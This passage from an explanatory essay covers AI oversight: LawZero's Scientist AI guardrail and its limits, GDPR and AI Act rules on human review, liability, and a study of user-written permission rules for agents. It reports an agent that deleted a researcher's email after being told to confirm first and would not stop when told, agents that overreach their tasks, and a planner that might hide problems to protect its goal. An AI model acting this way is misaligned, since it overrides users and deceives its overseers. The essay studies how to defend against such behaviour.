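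In the summer of 2026, LawZero published a formal safety case for Scientist AI, which relies on consequence-invariant training. The system's central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a given statement is true. The training data separates facts from claims. If a manager writes that diversions are harmless, the data records as a fact that the manager wrote this, and the Predictor has to estimate whether they are harmless. This is meant to stop it from repeating what people say. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with current assistants, whose training to please users leads them to choose answers for their effects.

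The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm above an acceptable level even with a safety check in place:

```
chance of a dangerous Predictor  ≤  C × R
```

Among the possible Predictors before training, some share of those with about the same overall error would be dangerous, and `R` is the largest such share at any level of error. `C` is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If `R` is at most one in a billion and `C` is at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

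Bengio and colleagues argue that `R` is tiny because serious harm would require many wrong answers that all support the same dangerous outcome, and that `C` is small because consequence-invariant training never rewards that outcome. The theorem follows easily from these assumptions, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether they are true. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly calculate `R` or `C` in practice.

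In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the Predictor wrongly approved 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, only 1 in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000. The paper warns that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and real mistakes often share a cause. A Predictor that wrongly predicts that neighbouring hospitals will always have free beds will underestimate the danger of every diversion.

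Even so, this is a much more developed defence of the claim about motives than Karnofsky's. It also still holds when plans are carried out automatically, because it depends on how LawZero trains the Predictor and not on who reads its answers. But it doesn't deal with the ambulance plan, because if the hospitals ask which plan would most reduce waiting times, an honest Predictor will rank turning ambulances away first. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that other people build from the Predictor.

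### The guardrail

LawZero's answer to harmful plans is a separate safety check, called a guardrail. It asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm is if the system goes ahead and if it doesn't. For the hospitals, a simplified version would be:

```
for plan in proposed_plans:
    rise = log_odds(harm, if we carry out the plan)
         - log_odds(harm, if we don't)
    if rise >= limit:
        block(plan)
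```

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose the harm is the death of a patient whom the hospitals turned away, and a plan raises its probability from 0.1% to 1%. The odds increase about tenfold and the log-odds rise by about 2.3. A limit of 0.5 on the rise in log-odds, which allows the odds to rise by about 65%, would block the plan.

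The guardrail works without anyone reading the plan, so it largely avoids the reporting problem for harms that its designers have specified. But they have to specify the right ones. If they count only deaths inside the emergency department, turning ambulances away may appear to reduce harm, because some patients will die elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of which harms to count to people, and call it a very difficult question that their paper doesn't resolve.

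Small risks can also accumulate. A plan that raises the odds of a death by 10% is well below the limit. But if 24 such plans take effect in a day and each raises the odds by another 10%, the odds become nearly ten times as high, about the same as under the single plan that the guardrail blocked. The safety case therefore needs a separate assumption that the whole sequence of decisions is safe enough, and it suggests giving the system a total risk budget.

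The safety case also assumes that holding back an answer is the cautious choice. This is reasonable when someone asks how to make a poison, but patients keep arriving at a hospital whether or not it has a plan. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent would need a conservative action to fall back on. The hospitals could use their normal staffing rules, but someone would have to write those rules and make sure they were safe.

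The hospitals also control the limit. If the guardrail blocks 1% of harmless plans, it stops about 100 a day, and managers will see those delays much more clearly than the deaths it prevents. Raising the limit would reduce the delays, so a hospital may have the same economic reason to weaken the guardrail as to dismiss a human reviewer. Bengio told Robert Wiblin in an April 2026 interview that somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity could simply remove the guardrail. A manager who only wanted fewer delays could remove it too.

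### From Scientist AI to an agent

Bengio also told Wiblin that people are demanding and building agents, and that after developing the guardrail, LawZero intends to design an agent using the same principles. The agent would use the Predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose what to do based on those estimates.

Bengio's proposed agent is similar to Karnofsky's program with `execute` as its last line, but with a more trustworthy `predict` function and an explicit safety test. Bengio is a leading advocate of AI that doesn't act, yet he now plans to build an agent from it, largely because people want agents. This is good evidence for the economic argument, although it doesn't show that his agent would be unsafe.

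He said that the mathematics behind the Predictor could provide the same kind of guarantees for an agent. The published theorem doesn't yet do this. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that its safety case doesn't by itself cover larger agentic systems, and that extending the work to agents is part of the organisation's current research. In the present design, the agency would lie in separate code around the Predictor. People could inspect this code, and much of the safety would depend on it and on whoever controlled it.

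The practical evidence is also limited. The safety case states what a process for separating facts from claims must achieve, but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million but would need billions to build a model that matches the best commercial systems. Critics worry that LawZero's technology will arrive too late to matter.

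### What a planner that doesn't act is still good for

The hospitals would need about 21 full-time reviewers to spend one minute on each of their 10,000 daily plans, which would cost about $5,000 a day at $30 an hour. But some users could afford to review every plan carefully. A laboratory that asks ten very important questions a year, for example, could have a dozen experts spend a month on each answer. If only a few organisations have the most powerful planners, such careful review might cover the most dangerous plans.

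In *Re: Passive AI*, a December 2005 mailing list message, Bostrom argued that a wise user could ask an oracle how to make the next steps in AI development safer, including how to avoid mistakes in using the oracle itself. An unwise user might ask dangerous questions, but would presumably have built a dangerous AI directly if the oracle hadn't existed. Bostrom thought it might be easier to persuade people to ask a few wise questions first than to persuade them to build a safe AI that transforms the world.

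This is a strong reply to the claim that no advice-only arrangement can last. A group with ten questions saves little by skipping the review and could lose a lot. But careful users can't control what others do, so the reply gets weaker as more organisations acquire similar planners. The reply also doesn't remove Yudkowsky's difficulty, because a dozen experts might spend a month on a plan and still not understand it.

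*AI Safety* (2026) describes how Scientist AI, a model that doesn't act, could also check the agents that people are already building. When an agent proposes a software update, for example, the surrounding system compares the consequences predicted by Scientist AI's Predictor with safety limits before allowing the update. Other, partly independent controls would cover some of what the Predictor misses.

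Demand for agents helps this proposal because buyers may also want something to check them. A guardrail that responds in seconds lets its owner keep most of the benefits of automation without giving up safety. If it caught 90% of extreme plans and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless ones, the hospitals would have to examine only about 101 blocked plans a day instead of all 10,000. Two people could split that work and spend ten minutes on each plan. One extreme plan would still get through every ten days, the same as with the careful human reviewers. Nobody has yet shown that Scientist AI can do this, or that it would be better than the automated checks companies already use.

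Finally, a planner with no hidden goals is worth having even if its owner carries out every plan automatically. When the hospitals discover they have been turning ambulances away, they can change the goal and expect an honest prediction of the new goal's effects. A planner trying to protect its old goal might hide the problem or mislead them about the correction. If Barak is right that tools and agents specialise, a safe predictor might supply most of the intelligence in future agents, leaving much less of the system to worry about.

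A non-acting predictor could also make dangerous agents more capable, since an agent can query it as easily as a person can. LawZero describes the Predictor as indifferent to moral principles, although it can predict whether an action would violate them. If somebody removed the guardrail and asked how to keep ambulances away from a city for as long as possible, the Predictor would assess each method as honestly as it would assess plans to shorten waiting times.

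## What could keep a human decision between plan and action?

Anyone who wants people to keep making the decision can try to change the quantities in the break-even rule by increasing the owner's losses from bad plans, raising the reviewer's detection rate or making review cheaper. A government can also forbid automatic execution, whether or not it would save the owner money.

| What the remedy changes | Examples |
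|---|---|
| Whether automatic execution is allowed | A ban on fully automated decisions about people, a rule that only a doctor may refuse treatment, limits on building agents at all |
| The loss the deployer bears | Fines, liability, insurance premiums |
| The detection rate | Planted errors, a second reviewer, prompts that make people stop and think |
| The cost of review | Approving whole plans, asking only about irreversible actions |

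State laws requiring a doctor's review didn't prevent the 1.2-second signatures reported at Cigna, so outright bans may not be enough, even though they look like the strongest remedy. Cigna disputes the figure, but a good test of any rule that reserves a decision for a person is still whether a 1.2-second signature would satisfy it.

### When a recommendation counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is a typical example. The EU's highest court treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody complains. An organisation may still decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if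 the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, made it much riskier for a firm to use the apparent loophole in the word "solely" by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and explained roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

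The CJEU disagreed. The German court hearing the case had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. The CJEU ruled that when a lender relies that strongly on a score, calculating it is itself an automated decision. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal properly, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the bank generally wouldn't know how the agency had reached the score.

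The same reasoning could apply to a planning tool. If a European insurer's doctors refused nearly every claim that its software marked for refusal, a court might treat the mark as the decision, and having a doctor sign each refusal in 1.2 seconds would be a poor defence. But the ruling concerned two separate companies, and Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that it rested on a factual finding about how banks behaved. Someone challenging an insurer would need similar evidence, most of which the insurer would hold.

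How often people overturn a tool's recommendations might also be misleading evidence. Even a careful doctor would follow an excellent tool in almost every case, and a careless firm could tell its staff to overturn one recommendation in 20 at random. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law leaves the required level of human involvement unclear, and that it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a person really made a decision.

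Article 22 covers only decisions about individuals. It wouldn't stop an agent from deleting a company's product database, and it probably wouldn't cover the hospital planner that turns ambulances away, because the planner never identifies the patients it harms. Even where the article applies, a firm that has the person's consent can act first and offer human review afterwards to those who ask. Few people may ask, given that Cigna expected only 5% to appeal.

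The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that a European Commission proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped the change.

### A warning about automation bias

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies design AI systems for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit. The current text of its rule on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly with systems that make recommendations for people to act on.

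These duties don't apply yet. The EU had planned to apply them to stand-alone systems in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The EU delayed the duties partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies would use to comply.

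A company might satisfy Article 14 without anyone examining a recommendation. It could build a clear display, add an override button and warn users not to trust the machine too much, and a doctor could still sign off on a recommendation after 1.2 seconds. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as simply a duty to warn users. They argue that because the article requires *effective* oversight, a warning that changes nobody's behaviour shouldn't be enough.

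A regulator would then have to prove that automation bias had occurred, which a single bad decision rarely shows. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest having experts examine the conditions of review, including when people made each decision. A record of 300,000 decisions at 1.2 seconds each would be strong evidence of automation bias.

They also point out that Article 14 places the duty on the provider, although the customer controls the reviewer's workload, training and deadlines. A separate article requires customers to choose competent overseers and support them, but doesn't mention automation bias. Some advisory tools may escape these duties because a provider can judge for itself that its system poses no significant risk. A provider can do so on the ground that the system isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. But people may follow the system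 anyway, which is the problem Article 14 was supposed to address.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm the identification separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing and border control. If each reviewer caught only 13.6% of mistakes, as Anthropic's hired testers did, two working independently would catch about 25%, so a second reviewer helps but can't replace careful reading.

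### Decisions that only a doctor may make

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers from letting an AI system, algorithm or other software tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do that, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

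A 1.2-second signature would fail this test, since nobody can consider a medical history in that time. The law also requires a doctor only for refusals, where a mistake would hurt the patient. Software can still approve claims instantly, so patients don't have to wait for a doctor to agree to their treatment. If each refusal takes a doctor four minutes at $150 an hour, it costs $10, so an insurer gains nothing by refusing a claim for less than that.

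An insurer could still try to avoid the law by saying that a refusal was based on coverage rather than medical necessity, an argument similar to Cigna's defence of its own system. The law also sets no minimum time for a review, so regulators would have to examine the insurer's records to learn whether its doctors read the files. And it doesn't apply to many employers who pay their staff's medical bills themselves, because federal law largely exempts their plans from state insurance rules.

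### Do such rules cost too much?

The usual objection is that firms bound by these rules will lose to firms that aren't. European politicians defended the delay to the AI Act partly as a way to protect competitiveness. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, agrees that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, but calls the changes mostly cosmetic and says the EU has only gained more time.

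A rule can make every competitor in a market better off. Once both freight brokers described earlier had stopped reviewing, a law requiring review would raise each broker's earnings from £8 million to £10 million a year, so each would have a selfish reason to support it.

A foreign broker outside the law could still take customers from brokers who must follow it. Governments can reduce this problem by applying the rule to anyone who sells in their market, as the AI Act does. Similarly, an insurer can't escape California's law by moving its software to Nevada. This approach works well for insurance, credit and hiring, where the affected people live in the regulated territory. It works much less well for scientific research, which can move abroad, and it doesn't help with warfare, which the AI Act excludes.

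### Making the owner pay

Liability raises `L`, the deployer's loss from a bad recommendation. Because it lets the deployer decide which plans need human review, it can cover activities that legislators didn't think to list. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* recommends liability rules that make firms bear the cost of rare disasters, so that careful firms don't lose out to reckless ones. A competitor gains less by skipping review if it also has to pay for the resulting harm.

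If a court blames whoever approved a plan instead of the owner, liability gives the owner a reason to employ someone to click "approve", even if that person catches no mistakes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control. Owners would not have this incentive if they were liable for harm whether or not an employee had approved the plan.

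Liability also can't make a firm pay more than it has. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million disaster, the expected harm was $10 per recommendation, of which the firm bore $1. Insurance could cover the rest, but the firm wouldn't willingly pay a $10 premium to avoid a $1 expected loss, so governments would have to require it, as many do for cars.

The effect would then depend on how the insurer sets the premium:

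| Premium for disasters, per recommendation | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| $10 whether or not anyone reviews | Drops even a reviewer who catches 90% of bad recommendations, because the review costs $0.50 and saves the firm only $0.45 in ordinary mistakes |
| $10 without review and $1 with a reviewer known to catch 90% | Keeps the reviewer, who saves it $9 in premiums |
| $10 without review and $5 with any human approval | Pays someone to approve everything in a few seconds |

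Insurance therefore helps only if the insurer can measure the detection rate. Insurers could measure it with planted errors, and might make these a condition of cover. But an insurer can't work out the right premium for a one-in-a-million disaster from a few years of claims, and a premium that is too low will encourage the risk it was supposed to discourage. Neither liability nor insurance works for a catastrophe large enough to destroy both the insurer and the courts.

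Competition may also draw AI companies to countries that shield them from lawsuits, while people elsewhere suffer some of the harm. Governments can respond by holding firms liable wherever the victims live, but this works only if the firm has property there or its home country enforces the judgment.

### Rules that users write in advance

People who are bad at answering prompts might decide better beforehand, when they aren't in the middle of something else. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 American adults who didn't work in software. They supervised an imaginary assistant through 18 actions in one day, including dealing with email and arranging an airport trip. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages, buying a $25 lounge pass or posting publicly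 that the user was travelling.

One group approved or refused every action. A second group approved or refused only the actions that an AI model flagged, which included all seven overreaching actions. A third group first wrote four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information, by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never".

| Arrangement | Participants | Overreaching actions blocked | Approved when the system asked |
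|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about every action | 34 | 60% | 40.3% |
| An AI model chose when to ask | 44 | 54% | 46.1% |
| User's own rules | 35 | 40% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who answered every prompt, after adjustment for differences between actions. Towards the end, Yan added people to the rules group without random assignment. Among the first 94 participants, whom the software assigned at random, the gap was 25 points, but only 16 of them were in the rules group, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 40 points.

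The main reason was that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to ordinary prompts. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Some participants had said before the task that the assistant should never take certain actions, but when those actions came up as prompts, they approved 24 out of 56.

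It's less clear why people who had written rules approved more. Part of the difference comes from who saw the prompts, since a "never" rule blocked the action before the person who wrote the rule could refuse it. But that can't explain why the group let through more overreach overall. They may have felt that their rules already protected them, but this is a guess, because Yan didn't ask for their reasons.

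The experiment is weak evidence about real harm. Nobody's money or messages were at risk, and some of the overreach was mild, such as calling the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone allowed and many people might welcome. The people who answered every prompt also did far better than Anthropic's testers, probably because more than a third of the actions were overreach and the session took only about 11 minutes.

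Written rules could still work if people made firmer choices. A "never" rule on private information would have stopped two overreaching actions without blocking anything the task required, yet only 10 of the 35 people chose it. Yan suggests showing users which future actions an "ask" rule would send back to them, and learning narrower rules from their answers, such as one that allows messages to a particular colleague. Another suggestion is to give users a short countdown in which to cancel a reversible action. This would save time, but it is automatic execution, because the action goes ahead if nobody is watching.

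### Fewer decisions, better prepared

Approving a whole plan takes less time than approving each step, and it can make problems easier to spot because the reviewer sees how the steps fit together. But the agent may depart from the plan once it starts, so the software should block any action outside it. For example, if a family approves a list of 12 payments, the bank connection can refuse a thirteenth. Blocking such actions is much harder for a plan like "improve the website", which leaves the agent to work out the steps.

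Telling the agent to stay within the plan isn't enough. Yan cites a safety researcher who instructed an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting her real email anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. To prevent this, software outside the model would have had to block each deletion until she approved it.

Asking only about irreversible actions saves even more time. Anthropic found that about 0.8% of the actions taken by its customers' agents appeared irreversible. If an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day and a person spends a minute on each, reviewing them all would take almost 17 hours, while reviewing the eight irreversible ones would take eight minutes, so the person would have time to read each one properly.

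The software first has to identify which actions are irreversible. Yan built a system in which a language model sorted an agent's tools by consequences such as deleting or spending. In a test that deliberately included ambiguous tools, a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%. Developers could instead treat every action as irreversible unless they had shown it to be reversible, but this would bring back many of the approval prompts they wanted to avoid.

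Mitchell and colleagues collect ways to improve the remaining decisions. Reviewers could write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't become their starting point. At an important step, the software could prompt reviewers to state what assumption their approval rests on, or offer several options instead of a single plan to accept or reject. Offering options would restore part of Karnofsky's original design, in which the user saw other options that had scored well.

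These methods take time. A doctor who makes a diagnosis before seeing the AI's has to do the work and also check the AI's answer, which is reasonable before a dangerous operation but not for 10,000 staffing plans a day. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also recommend limiting what an agent may do without approval, using software to check anything that doesn't require judgement, and presenting related changes together.

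Mitchell and colleagues' proposals for the workplace may matter more than screen design. They propose that the person who reviews a plan shouldn't benefit from its approval, and that employers should reward careful scrutiny instead of the number of cases completed. No screen design would have removed the pressure to work faster that Debby Day described at Cigna. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that an employer who measures reviewers could use the data to judge staff instead of to improve oversight.

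Most of these ideas come from research on older systems or other kinds of AI, and the paper doesn't test them together on agents. It also cites early evidence that users dislike designs that reduce their reliance on AI, so a vendor that slows users down may lose customers to one that doesn't. But the user often isn't the buyer, and a hospital that has to pay for mistakes may prefer the slower product. Design changes are therefore most likely to last where liability or regulation gives the buyer a reason to want them.

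### Will institutions hold on to control?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep control for more ordinary reasons. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society as people learned to use them. They argue that slow change in organisations, laws and habits limits AI's effects more than its capabilities do, and that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in a study of hospital patients.

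Narayanan and Kapoor also think that businesses will want to control AI, because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes, and that regulation will strengthen this incentive. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. The history of robotaxis fits this view well. In 2023 a car run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and California suspended the company's permits. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year, while its more cautious rival Waymo kept expanding.

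The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that doubts about agents' reliability and security have become a barrier to their adoption. It also warns that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so developers need stronger incentives to use them. Businesses can therefore have an interest in controlling agents and still control them poorly.

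One objection is that competition can force cautious firms to follow a bold one. Programmers gave up most of their approvals in only about five years. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that programmers can usually test the work and undo mistakes, and that reckless firms in other fields will fail as Cruise did. The second point is persuasive when accidents are frequent, visible and traceable to the firm. But a firm with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster will probably look successful for years, and its cautious competitors may go out of business first. Reluctance to adopt agents should also weaken as they become more reliable.

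They describe many ways to control AI without having a person approve each plan, including audits, monitoring and automatic limits that shut a system down when something goes wrong. If they are right, people may stay in charge of AI in general while letting it carry out most of its recommendations. That would ease concerns about a gradual loss of control, but it wouldn't protect the first patient whose ambulance an AI planner turns away.

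### Building only tools

Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, physicists who founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn and others, want governments to stop anyone from building the most dangerous agents. Tegmark's 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars* argues for "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps them achieve particular goals. Such tools could still diagnose diseases, drive cars and speed up research.

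Aguirre draws a more precise boundary in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He worries about systems that are highly autonomous, broadly general and very intelligent, and would allow systems that lack at least one of these traits. A program that predicts protein shapes may be very intelligent but is narrow and passive, while a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A general planner that only gives advice could also be allowed, but Tallinn's short loop would make it autonomous.

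Aguirre therefore proposes legal limits on computing power rather than relying on developers to promise to leave out the loop. The limits would be 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running it. Governments can count specialised chips far more easily than they can measure autonomy. He would also impose strict liability on the developers of systems that combine all three properties, with easier treatment for systems that are clearly weak, narrow or passive. Building a tool would then be cheaper and safer for the developer. But a fixed limit on computing will allow more capable systems as programming methods improve, so governments would have to keep lowering it.

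Countries might refuse such limits for fear of falling behind, especially if agents would speed up economic growth as much as Sytsma's model for RAND suggests. Tegmark replies that nobody knows how to control a machine much more intelligent than people, so the country that builds one first would lose control along with everyone else instead of gaining its power. The United States and China would therefore each have a selfish reason to stop their own companies, even without trusting each other, and could do so with safety standards like those for medicines and aircraft.

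This reply is strong if both governments believe that control would fail. A government that thinks it can control the machine, or that its rival soon will, still has a reason to race. Mutual inspection of chips could ease its fear of the rival, but only an honest assessment of the technology could correct its belief that it can control the machine.

Even a fully enforced ban on powerful agents would not affect most of the decisions in this section. Cigna's claims system, for example, was a narrow program well within any limit Aguirre proposes.
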